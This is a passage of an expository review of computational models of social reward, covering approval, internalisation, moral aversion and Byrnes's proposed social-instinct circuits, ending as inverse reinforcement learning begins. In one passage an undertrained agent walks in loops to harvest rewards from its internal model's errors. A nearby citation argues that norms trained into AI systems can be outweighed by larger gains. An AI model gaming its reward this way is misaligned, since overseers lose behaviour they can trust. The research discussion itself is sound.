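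The researchers then trained artificial agents under similar conditions. An agent's reward was the apples it collected plus an intrinsic reward for reputation:

intrinsic reward = −α × max(group average − own cleaning, 0) − β × max(own cleaning − group average, 0)

This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with cleaning in place of money. Each agent had an α between 2.4 and 3.0 and a β between 0.16 and 0.20. The amounts of cleaning are running totals that fade by 3% per step. If the group average is 10, α is 2.7 and β is 0.18, an agent that has cleaned 6 units loses 10.8 in reward, and one that has cleaned 14 loses 0.72. In the anonymous condition, the agents received very noisy information about how much the others had cleaned.

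| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Group score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The agents reproduced the main human result, that groups clean more and earn more when players are identifiable. Both agents and people also relied more on taking turns at the river and less on dividing it into territories when they were identifiable, although the difference in turn-taking was small among people. Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier models of cooperation in Cleanup would not predict an effect of anonymity, because those agents respond to rewards or actions regardless of who is responsible. They accept that other models might explain the results equally well.

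They also write that anonymity destroys cooperation, which overstates the human result. Anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones. Some of this cleaning was probably self-interested, since people who cleaned while the rest of their group cleaned little collected about 150 apples on average, compared with 110 in groups where nobody cleaned much.

People in the identifiable condition said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning. Their average rating was 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8 in the anonymous condition. But players in both conditions could also fine each other, giving up 4 points to take 40 from someone else. Free riders are easier to single out when players are identifiable, so players may have cleaned partly to avoid fines.

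The agents' reward is also an odd model of approval. Hughes and colleagues describe it as a preference for a better reputation than others have, but an agent does best by cleaning exactly as much as the average and is slightly penalized for cleaning more. Agents form no opinions of each other. Each compares its own cleaning with what it can see of the others' cleaning, so anonymity affects an agent only by hiding the others from it. A third condition, in which a player can see everyone's bar but knows that nobody can see hers, could separate the effect of not seeing others from the effect of not being seen. The agents' reward function would give her the same reason to clean as in the identifiable condition, whereas a wish for approval would give her less.

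The model also depends on a reward that the researchers chose by hand and on the assumption that all players know cleaning earns a good reputation. In many real groups, people disagree about what deserves approval.

### When nobody can know

In 2017, Northover and colleagues pooled the available experiments in two meta-analyses, *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, and found no evidence that pictures of eyes affect how much people give or whether they give anything. Izuma and colleagues cite early experiments in which such pictures seemed to make people more generous, which would have suggested that a very crude cue can trigger the concern for reputation. There is better evidence that observers matter when they are real or seem real, since people then have a reason to think that someone will form an opinion of them.

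Anonymous giving is harder to explain by a desire for approval. Izuma and colleagues describe earlier brain-scanning experiments in which donors were guaranteed anonymity. In one, the striatum responded when a charity received money through a compulsory transfer, which earned the participant no credit. It responded more strongly when the participant gave voluntarily. This suggests that people can find others' gains rewarding without approval. The additional response to voluntary giving might come from the pleasure of choosing to help, or from people's approval of themselves.

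A habit of giving, learned from being thanked in the past, might explain a single anonymous gift but not twenty years of them. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten unrewarded gifts would reduce the learned value of giving to about 11% of what it was. A woman who gives anonymously every month must be getting some reward from it now, perhaps from thinking about the people she helps or imagining how others would admire her if they knew.

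### When doing right brings scorn

A nurse discovers that a popular surgeon has falsified his records. She thinks reporting him is right, but expects most of her colleagues to shun her if she does. If she only wanted to be liked at work, she would keep quiet. The donors in the scanner and the players in Cleanup never faced this conflict, because others approved of the same actions that helped people.

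She may report him because her concern for his patients outweighs the loss of approval. In the self-esteem model, scorn also hurts less when people expect it. With the average parameters, a colleague's snub lowers her self-esteem by 0.08 if she was sure the colleague would approve, and has no effect if she fully expected it. But if approval is itself a reward, she loses it every day that her colleagues avoid her, whether or not she expected them to.

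She may also want the approval of different people, such as her father, nurses at other hospitals, or a public that will one day learn the truth. People care more about some opinions than others, so a realistic model needs a separate weight for each person's approval. But researchers would have to estimate these weights from her other choices before using them to explain this one. Otherwise, they could always find someone who would have approved of whatever she did.

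## How social rewards become a person's own standards

Internalisation is the process by which standards first enforced by other people's reactions come to motivate a person even when nobody reacts. Many people, for example, keep tidying kitchens that nobody else sees. If a boy's only reward for clearing the table were his mother's thanks, we would expect him to stop soon after he moved out.

Many adults follow even pointless rules when no one is watching. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) describes online experiments in which 55 to 70% of anonymous participants followed an arbitrary and costly rule. Such people may carry an internal copy of others' reactions, may have come to dislike certain actions for their own sake, or may have worked out what others value and adopted those values.

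### An internal copy of the caregiver's reactions

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner that copies its caregiver's reactions. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the agent reaches the square. A four-step route earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Without the caregiver, the same route earns −0.18, so the agent does better by turning on the spot, which carries no penalty. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to reach the square over 6,000 episodes with the caregiver, but its performance quickly fell to zero when the caregiver left.

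Another agent also had an internal social reward model, a neural network that takes in a situation and an action and predicts how much the caregiver would reward them. The agent stores the rewards it gets from the caregiver and trains the network to match them. Its total reward at each step is:

total reward = environmental reward + P × social reward + (1 − P) × internal reward

P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

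The internal reward lasts because the network trains only on feedback from when the caregiver was present, so an evening alone does not teach it that clearing the table is worthless. If the caregiver stays but stops responding, the behaviour should fade, because P is still 1 and the network trains on a social reward of zero. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not simulate this case, but studies of real families could test whether a child's habit fades when a parent is indifferent but not when the parent is absent.

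The agent could also learn new things from its internal reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Agents that spent another 6,000 episodes learning from the internal reward did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards, though ten runs may be too few to detect a modest difference. The internal model only has to recognise success, which is easier than planning a whole route as the agent must. Similarly, someone who knows what a clean kitchen looks like can work out how to clean an unfamiliar one.

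When the internal model was trained on too little feedback, it made the agent perform worse. With a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the square less and less often. In one example, it walked in loops, collecting rewards that came from the model's errors. Each doubling of the feedback cut the model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more piece of feedback would be less than the effort of providing it.

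In a final task, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached the square, which was possible only if the agent moved a boulder. The agent with an internal model kept helping after the caregiver left, while the one without it stopped. The helpful agent had learned that the caregiver liked this outcome. Its helping was not driven by vicarious reward, because it had no estimate of the other player's wellbeing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real parent might praise the child for moving the boulder, and that their agent would then treat moving boulders as the goal.

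This simulation assumes that predicted approval is rewarding and leaves out why, which is the hardest part of internalisation to explain. A woman may know exactly what would have pleased her former manager and not care. A fuller model would have to specify whose reactions a person internalises.

Later papers address related problems in artificial agents. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that sanction themselves and receive the sanction as a reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews work on agents that follow norms and notes that none of the studies in one group explicitly mentions reward gaming, the kind of failure that produced the loops. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), which is about trained AI systems, argues that reward can instil a norm only by attaching a loss to breaking it,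 which a larger gain can outweigh. The internal reward fits that description, since an agent that gets 0.4 from it for reaching the green square will go to an equally close square if the environment offers 0.5 there.

### Unease attached to actions

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, explains moral aversion through two kinds of learning, without an internal copy of anyone's reactions. In his account, model-based learning relies on outcome-based values, while model-free learning produces action-based values, which attach to an action itself, regardless of what it would lead to now. In the standard demonstration, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, because pressing still has a high value even though food does not.

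Cushman argues that people acquire moral aversions in the same way. A girl who hits her brother sees him cry and gets scolded, so hitting acquires a negative value, and she may later dislike doing it even when it would hurt nobody. This could explain why most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but few would push a man in front of it to save the five. Pushing people usually ends badly, while flipping switches usually doesn't. People can also learn these values through observation and instruction, without having pushed anyone themselves. The theory could also explain why poisoning someone seems worse than withholding the antidote, since model-free learning attaches values mainly to the actions available in a situation and much less to doing nothing.

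Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tested whether people dislike violent actions that they know to be harmless. They asked some of their 108 participants to hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smash a rubber hand with a rock, fire a replica handgun in his face, draw a rubber knife across his throat and smack a realistic baby doll against a table. Others watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar movements without violence, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance increases under some kinds of stress.

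| Average change in resistance from baseline | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend violence | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

People who performed the violence had a significantly stronger stress response than those who watched it or performed harmless actions, and the difference appeared before they acted. If the stress came only from imagining an injured man, watching should have been just as stressful. However, 33 participants had no usable physiological data, and people who watched reported feeling as bad as those who took part. The harmless actions also involved objects rather than a person, so some of the stress may have come from doing something very rude to a stranger. Asking participants to pretend to cut the man's hair would have been a better comparison.

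Imagined outcomes probably matter too. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They were more stressed when they could see her than when they communicated with her by text, although the instruction to shock her was the same.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes*, developed a questionnaire to separate aversion to actions from aversion to outcomes. It asks, for example, how upset people would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife or to see a footballer break his leg. According to Cushman, dislike of the actions strongly predicted whether people condemned sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Dislike of the outcomes predicted it weakly at best.

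But an aversion is not yet a moral judgement. Ayars (2016) objects that people find many actions unpleasant without thinking them wrong. A new nurse may hate putting needles into children and still be sure that vaccination is right. Something else must determine whether unease like hers becomes a standard.

### Learning what other people value

A child also has to decide how to treat people she has never met, in situations that nobody has praised or punished. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, argue that she can do this because she learns how much different people's interests count, rather than which actions to avoid. In their model, an agent's utility is:

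U = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × Σ vⱼ × welfare of person j

Here c measures the agent's concern for others in general, and vⱼ measures how much she values person j. This value is her personal feeling for j plus the weight of each principle that applies to him. The five principles cover family, members of her group, people with whom she has a reciprocal relationship, a wider circle of cooperative people, and everyone. A sixth weight, on herself, determines c. If a woman gives weights of 0.5 to family, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to everyone, and no other principle or special feeling applies, she values a brother in her group at 0.8, a neighbour from her group at 0.3 and a foreigner at 0.1. A child who knows these weights can predict how she will treat somebody new.

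The child infers the weights from what people do, using Bayes' rule. Suppose her grandmother would help a stranded foreigner 73% of the time if she cared about everyone, but only 12% of the time if she cared only about family. If the child starts out undecided, one act of help makes her 86% sure that her grandmother cares about everyone (0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12)), and a second makes her 97% sure. She also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so she learns something about the neighbours from watching her grandmother.

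Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by its family and its own group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained unsure about the other group's.

Knowing someone's values does not make a person share them, so the learner in the model also wants its weights to be close to those of the people it values. Suppose a girl values her mother three times as much as a neighbour. If her mother gives strangers a weight of 0.1 and the neighbour gives them 0.5, she does best by giving them 0.2. As she adopts her mother's values, she may come to care about more people, whose values then influence hers as well. This is one answer to whose standards people internalise, but the wish to share loved ones' values is an assumption, as are the rewarding predictions in the later simulation.

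A person can come to care about people whom nobody around her values, which averaging other people's values cannot explain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore also model a wish for consistency between a person's principles and feelings. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who becomes attached to Jim, a man escaping slavery, although Huck's principles give Jim little weight. Huck can reduce the conflict by caring less about Jim or by giving more weight to everyone, which also benefits people he has never met. Similarly, hating one person can narrow someone's principles.

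The 2017 results come from simulations. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used a related model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* to learn from people's moral judgements and generalise them to decisions by autonomous vehicles. Their study tests whether the weights can summarise adult judgements, but not whether children acquire the weights this way.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats approval and disapproval as information about what is normative, which anyone who sees or hears of them can use. A pupil who watches a classmate get scolded for copying can learn the rule without being rewarded or punished. The network in *Value Internalization* would learn nothing from the classmate's scolding, because it trains only on the agent's own rewards.

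### When the reason for a rule lapses

Suppose a mother praises her daughter for keeping peanuts out of the house because the girl's brother is allergic. Years later, the daughter shares a flat with people who have no allergies. The three explanations of internalisation predict different behaviour from her in the flat.

| | Internal reward model | Action-based value | Inferred values |
|---|---|---|---|
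| Nobody in the flat has an allergy | she still avoids peanuts | she feels uneasy about buying them | she buys them |
| She buys them often and nothing bad happens | the internal reward for avoiding them stays the same | her unease fades | she has nothing to unlearn |
| A guest is allergic to eggs | she has no particular reason to avoid eggs | she feels no unease about eggs | she keeps eggs out |

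These predictions depend on what she learned. If her mother relaxed the rule whenever the brother was away, an internal reward model could learn the exception. Cushman also thinks that people use outcome-based values alongside action-based ones, so his theory is consistent with her buying peanuts and feeling uneasy about it. But if unease keeps her from ever buying them, she will never have the harmless experiences that would reduce it.

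The pretend violence resembles a rule whose reason no longer applies. Participants knew that nobody would get hurt, and only one refused to perform any of the actions, yet the others showed physical signs of stress. They seem to have acted on their knowledge of the outcome without losing their aversion, as Cushman's combination of values predicts. He also cites research in which people still condemned consensual incest between siblings after accepting that it had harmed no one.

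A rule that seems to have outlived its original reason may have a different one. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2021) models the idea that a harmless act can be wrong because it would do harm if everyone did it. A man who won't pick a single flower in a public park may be reasoning this way rather than remembering a scolding. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* (Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini, 2015) found that people may meet others' expectations when nobody can reward or punish them, if they consider those expectations legitimate. This is easier to explain if people evaluate the grounds for a standard than if they only replay old reactions. Gächter and colleagues' arbitrary rule in itself gave participants no such grounds, but those who followed it may have respected rules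 in general or thought that others expected them to comply.

Ayars also objected that there was little evidence that people with different histories of reward make different moral judgements. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, created such histories in four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and breaking it for an apparently greater good, and saw what happened after each decision. Breaking the rule always turned out well for one group, and following it always turned out well for the other. In the first experiment, the share of participants who chose to break the rule rose from 52% to 68% in the group for whom breaking it turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% in the other group.

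People's experience therefore changed how much they relied on rules, but apparently not by changing the values they attached to particular actions. Most participants' choices fitted models in which people learn how likely each kind of decision is to turn out well. In the second experiment, Maier and colleagues also asked participants to imagine actions that are usually harmful but would do no harm in this case, such as firing a prop gun. A model-free learner should be less averse to these actions after breaking rules has turned out well, but participants with that experience were no less averse than the others.

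Thirteen imagined decisions may be too few to change an aversion that people have built up since childhood. Participants also learned from the consequences of their choices rather than from anyone's praise or blame, so the experiments do not test whether people carry an internal copy of a caregiver's reactions.

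## How an innate drive can recognise another person's feelings

The formulas for sympathy and approval represent another person's feelings as a number. A human brain has to work out that number from what it knows about people, nearly all of which it has learned. Suppose a woman gets a message from a friend who says she is "fine, honestly", and realises from the wording that her friend is miserable. If concern for friends is an innate drive, this realisation has to trigger an innate reaction. But no gene can specify which of her brain cells will represent the friend, the phrase or the misery, because that depends on what she has learned during her life. The grounding problem is how fixed innate circuitry can respond to concepts that a person has to learn.

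Steven Byrnes proposes an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that revises his 2024 online essay of the same name. Much of his hypothesis about how the brain could do this is untested.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts with random connections and acquires knowledge over a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that supply the innate drives. His model for such a circuit is the one that controls hunger. When an animal is undernourished, one group of cells in the hypothalamus makes it feel hungry, makes food rewarding, and reduces its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The neurons that Liu and colleagues found active in isolated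 mice are also in the hypothalamus.

On this view, the cortex holds a huge number of unlabelled patterns. One pattern may make another more likely, but nothing marks either as representing a friend or an insult. Knowing roughly which area of the cortex handles sights and which handles sounds doesn't help much. Byrnes points out that you might be thrilled to hear that Xiu finds you cute but embarrassed to hear that Fang does, even though both involve the same kinds of data.

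In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of an earlier series, Byrnes raises a problem with each of two quick solutions. The genome could wire the right cells to the drive, but these cells acquire their meaning only after birth. The brain could instead learn the connection, but learning needs a corrective signal, and the reward that would normally provide it is what needs explaining.

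### Crude detectors train flexible predictors

Byrnes starts with innate detectors in the steering subsystem. A spider detector, for example, responds to a simple pattern of shape and movement, so it also reacts to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still. He argues that nearly all animals have similar detectors for their own species, since they treat its members differently from everything else when they mate, fight and raise young. In people, these detectors would respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. A review by Shultz, Klin and Jones, *Neonatal Transitions in Social Behavior and Their Implications for Autism*, provides some independent support for this. It reports that newborns have reflex-like responses that direct their attention towards caregivers.

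When one of these detectors fires, it triggers a fast, involuntary shift of attention to the other person, which Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex. The 2024 essay called it a "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He changed the name to stress its similarity to reflexes such as startling at a loud noise.

The next component is the short-term predictor, a small learning system that receives patterns from the cortex and learns to predict an innate reaction. It learns from its errors, as the girl in the canteen does, with the innate reaction in place of the reward. After a man has seen a few spiders, his predictor responds to whatever was active in his cortex when he saw them, such as the concept of a spider or the look of a web. The predictor's output can then trigger the reaction by itself, so he shudders when his wife tells him there is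 a spider on his collar. In the same way, the social attention reflex can occur when someone thinks of an absent friend.

Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, for example, goslings imprint on an object they see, normally their mother but occasionally a boot or a box, and then follow it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor during these hours, after which the predictor permanently stops learning. The gosling can then recognise one particular goose, although its genes contain no description of her. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in applying his model, not as an established account of imprinting.

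Byrnes (2025) explains in *Social drives 1* why the predictor has to be part of the reward function. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a man would soon learn to avoid the unpleasantness by closing his eyes. With the predictor, his belief that a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. People can therefore also get a reward just by thinking. If a woman realises an hour after a meeting that her manager's puzzling remark was a compliment, she gets the reward at that moment.

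### Reading others with a predictor trained on oneself

A face detector can signal that somebody is there, but not that the person is sad. To recognise feelings, Byrnes proposes a predictor that learns from a person's own feelings. As a child senses the state of her body, she forms concepts of feelings such as pleasure and pain. The predictor learns which of her concepts tend to be active when her steering subsystem's own pleasure signal is active. The 2026 version calls this predictor an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own body).

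The concept finder must learn only while she is paying attention to her own feelings. When she reads about a furious hero, her concept of rage is active, but she may not be angry. If the predictor for anger kept learning, this mismatch would count as an error and weaken the predictor's link to the concept. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty such scenes would reduce the link to about 12% of its original strength. Byrnes therefore proposes that the learning rate drops to zero when her attention is elsewhere, but the predictor still produces an output. Similarly, the internal reward model that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated retains what it learned because it does not train while the caregiver is away.

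The concept finder can now provide information about someone else. When a woman meets a friend, Byrnes's account goes as follows:

1. Her friend's face or voice sets off a detector, which triggers the social attention reflex.
2. The reflex draws her attention to her friend and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body.
3. Her concepts of feelings are no longer tied to what she feels herself, so they settle on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts. If her friend is smiling, this activates her concept of pleasure, because she has learned from her own life that smiling goes with pleasure.
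4. The concept finder responds to the concept of pleasure just as it would if the pleasure were hers.
5. A gate in the steering subsystem lets this signal through only during the reflex, so a signal that gets through indicates how another person seems to feel.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and faster than ordinary empathy, and the person need not share the other's feeling. Their steering subsystem can therefore respond to a friend's pain with distress and to a bully's pain with delight, which a model that only copies feelings can't do. The decoder in Yoshida and Man's simulations also learned from an agent's own state, but it required a visible display of the other agent's state, whereas the concept finder can use anything a person knows, including the wording of a message.

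The account implies that innate social reactions depend directly on what other people feel, but not on what they see or think. For example, the hypothalamus has circuits for pain, pleasure and arousal but none for saxophones, so it can't respond directly to the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

### The compassion and spite circuit

Byrnes combines the reading of another person's pleasure with two other quantities. The first is a friend-or-enemy variable, which is positive for someone who feels like an ally and negative for someone who feels like an opponent. The second is the brief jump in physiological arousal, or alertness, on recognising someone, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A man may therefore react more strongly to his manager's mood than to his neighbour's, even if he likes them equally.

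Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams, without an equation. The simplest way to write it is to multiply the three quantities:

```
when a person is detected or brought to mind:
    shift attention to them and away from own body
    feeling = output of the pleasure predictor   (−1 to +1, learning off)
    side    = +1 if friend, −1 if enemy
    arousal = own momentary arousal              (0 to 1)
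    reward  = arousal × side × feeling
```

Suppose Maya is waiting for a train when a former teacher whom she likes smiles at her. Maya's pleasure predictor gives 0.6, the teacher counts as a friend (1), and Maya's arousal is 0.9 because she still finds the teacher a little intimidating. The reward is 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.54. If a neighbour smiles in the same way but raises her arousal only to 0.3, the reward is 0.18. If an old rival (−1) smiles and raises her arousal as much as the teacher did, the reward is −0.54. If the rival has just missed his train and the predictor gives −0.6, the reward at the same arousal is 0.54.

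Multiplication is a simplification, because Byrnes thinks very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed. He also leaves open how the brain sets the friend-or-enemy variable. People who bring good things into someone's life probably move towards "friend", but he expects many other influences.

### Why sympathy and approval could share a circuit

The reward in the pseudocode depends on whether the teacher is pleased, not on whether she is pleased with Maya. Byrnes argues that people can still come to want approval without a separate detector for whether somebody's feelings are about them. Someone who looks you in the eye, says hello or talks to you will trigger your social attention reflex repeatedly, perhaps once a second or more, and is probably thinking about you at the time. The circuit is therefore especially active when the other person's feelings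 are likely to concern you. Maya's reward arrives while she is thinking that her teacher is glad to see her, so she learns to want that.

The 2024 essay based this argument largely on a proposed innate detector for eye contact. The 2026 version is simpler and relies mainly on how common such encounters are.

Byrnes names the circuit's rewards according to the occasions on which they occur.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
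|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to feel good about you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes thinks sympathy and the wish for approval can differ in strength within one person, even if one circuit produces both, because people differ in what sets off the reflex. A woman who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of her rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will care more about being admired. He speculates that many autistic people react readily to a distant voice but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, which leaves their wish for admiration weak relative to their compassion. He also predicts that people with generally low arousal will care more about status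 relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

### Looking away from suffering

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, and helping is only one way to end the unpleasantness. A man who passes a homeless woman on his way to work could look at his phone instead. He could focus on her dirty coat, so that he hardly sees her as a person, or decide that she is a fraud, which would make him see her as an enemy. He could also come to see her as unimportant, which would lower his arousal, or persuade himself that she likes living outdoors. Byrnes lists these five mechanisms and uses them to explain dehumanisation. Each one changes a step in the pseudocode, and a person has a motive to use any of them when helping would be a burden.

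Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion. Anxiety can also keep people's attention on something they would rather ignore, and other drives, such as love, may do the same.

The two rewards can conflict. If a man's friend is unhappy and refuses treatment, Sympathy Reward gives him some motive to slip an antidepressant into her drink, but Approval Reward gives him a motive not to, because she would be furious if she found out. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is usually stronger in such conflicts, so on his account much of people's respect for each other's wishes comes from wanting to be liked.

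### Status and social norms

The account treats the pursuit of prestige as a wish for approval, especially from people who seem important. Byrnes used to think we want approval from those we admire, but he now thinks the apparent stakes of dealing with them matter more, so a manager's praise can thrill even someone who only mildly admires her. He mentions that his nine-year-old son constantly tried to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. Status that rests on fear would need a separate circuit, one that responds to another person's apparent fear or submission instead of their pleasure.

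People would follow norms because they want their friends, and others they look up to, to approve of how they live. They wouldn't have to wait for anyone to notice, because imagining a friend's approval brings a small reward immediately. Byrnes suspects that some people imagine such approval thousands of times a day, often without realising it, and that we call the result pride. This would help explain why predicted approval is rewarding, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assumed in their simulation. It also suggests that people will adopt the standards of those whose approval they want. Byrnes observes, for example, that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

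Someone who is certain that nobody will find out may still feel uneasy about breaking a norm, just as they may feel nervous sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside. Byrnes expects this unease at least in the short term, but he does not claim that it will outlast years of getting away with it.

The same motive also leads people to enforce norms. If a girl's friends admire honesty, she can win their approval by being honest or by criticising a liar in front of them.

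### Evidence and conjecture

Byrnes describes the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems as "rock-solid" in his mind. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning and, with less confidence, about the readings of others' feelings. He calls the specific social circuits much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". The behavioural predictions depend on these circuits, the least certain part of the model. Everyday examples of spite or status-seeking support the circuits only weakly, because other theories also predict that people enjoy praise and dislike their enemies.

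Animal experiments support some of the components. Byrnes argues that rodent studies have clearly shown that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can control innate social behaviour. He also cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them, and a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. A friend-or-enemy variable would fit the Bartal result well. But he points out that rats may simply find other rats' happy squeaks rewarding, without using learned concepts to read their feelings. He found no evidence either way on whether rats put effort into making a hated rat suffer.

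Nobody has identified the cells that would represent friend or enemy. Byrnes can only guess where the social attention reflex is, and the 2026 version is even less definite than the 2024 essay.

### Objections

*How would norm enforcement start?* One reader objected that criticising a liar shows that you value honesty only if people already know that critics value what they defend. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody could learn that punishing wins approval. Byrnes replied that punishment can begin with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister wants sushi, her sister is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. People see many such quarrels and learn that anger at someone usually means disapproval of what that person is doing. They can then use anger to show others what they value, even when the offence is as harmless as wearing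 the wrong jeans. This sequence is plausible, but Byrnes has not worked out its first step, how a conflict changes the friend-or-enemy variable.

Another reader cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 63% of respondents said they would help a wounded enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. But the circuit seems to predict that they would enjoy his pain. Byrnes answered that the variable depends on what a person is paying attention to and can change within a second or two. A soldier looking at the uniform may see an enemy, then look at the face and see a frightened boy. Byrnes added that some people take pride in showing mercy. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. If researchers can infer the variable only from how the soldier reacts, they can explain kindness and cruelty equally well.

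Byrnes acknowledges that one could avoid the grounding problem by rejecting the premise that the brain learns so much from scratch. If people were born with circuits that recognise a sad face as sad, they would need much less of the machinery he proposes. When a reader suggested that people have innate responses to facial expressions, he replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He added that people quickly notice things that set off innate reactions, such as a foul smell or a ball flying at them, but often miss fleeting expressions. These are arguments against relying mainly on faces, but infants could still have some innate responses to a laugh or a cry. The newborns' responses described by Shultz and colleagues do not show whether they do, since a newborn can turn towards a caregiver without recognising how she feels.

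If believing that a friend is happy is rewarding, the easiest way to get the reward would be to believe it whether or not it is true. In the online edition of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes replies that what people see and know limits what they can think. Someone who knows that Sally is unhappy can't directly think that she is happy, though wishful thinking sometimes leads him to that belief indirectly. Byrnes also believes that wishing Sally were happy would not activate the same signal as believing that she is, but he declines to explain why in public, so readers can't assess that part of his answer.

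### How to test the circuit

Psychological experiments may reveal little about whether the proposed circuit exists. A reader suggested measuring activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning while participants think about admirable and blameworthy sides of the same person. If people can't see someone as both a friend and an enemy at the same instant, the two sets of muscles should mostly be active at different times. Byrnes was sceptical, because a mixed expression might come from two reactions in quick succession and researchers can't be sure what a participant is thinking about. He also expects a nervous speaker's arousal to jump when she makes eye contact with someone in the audience, but says the opposite result would probably not change his mind about anything important, which suggests that neither result would be strong evidence for the circuit.

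Byrnes puts more hope in tracing neurons. Researchers could find the brainstem cells that detect faces, follow their connections and study each target in turn. A complete map of the connections in a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, would speed up the search. Cells that control the social attention reflex should respond to the sight, sound and touch of another animal, and activating them should briefly weaken the influence of the animal's own bodily sensations on its cortex.

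If researchers found cells that might encode "friend" and "enemy", they could switch them on and off while a rat decides whether to free a trapped companion. Activating the enemy cells should stop the rat from helping. If rats have the whole circuit, including spite, the rat should also learn to press a lever that makes its companion's situation worse.

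## Inferring social motives from behaviour

Until researchers can trace social circuits in the human brain, an observer has to work out people's motives from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this computationally by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

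### From choices to rewards

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for inferring reward functions from behaviour. They assumed that the observed person acts optimally, and searched for reward functions under which her behaviour would be optimal. Many functions qualify, including one that assigns zero reward to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. If a man always orders the soup, the observer learns that he prefers it to the stew and the salad, but not which of those two he likes better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour under most models of choice, not only under perfect optimisation.

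Bayesian methods give each candidate reward function a probability instead of looking for a single winner. They also allow for mistakes, usually with the softmax formula from the canteen example. After each choice, the observer updates with Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

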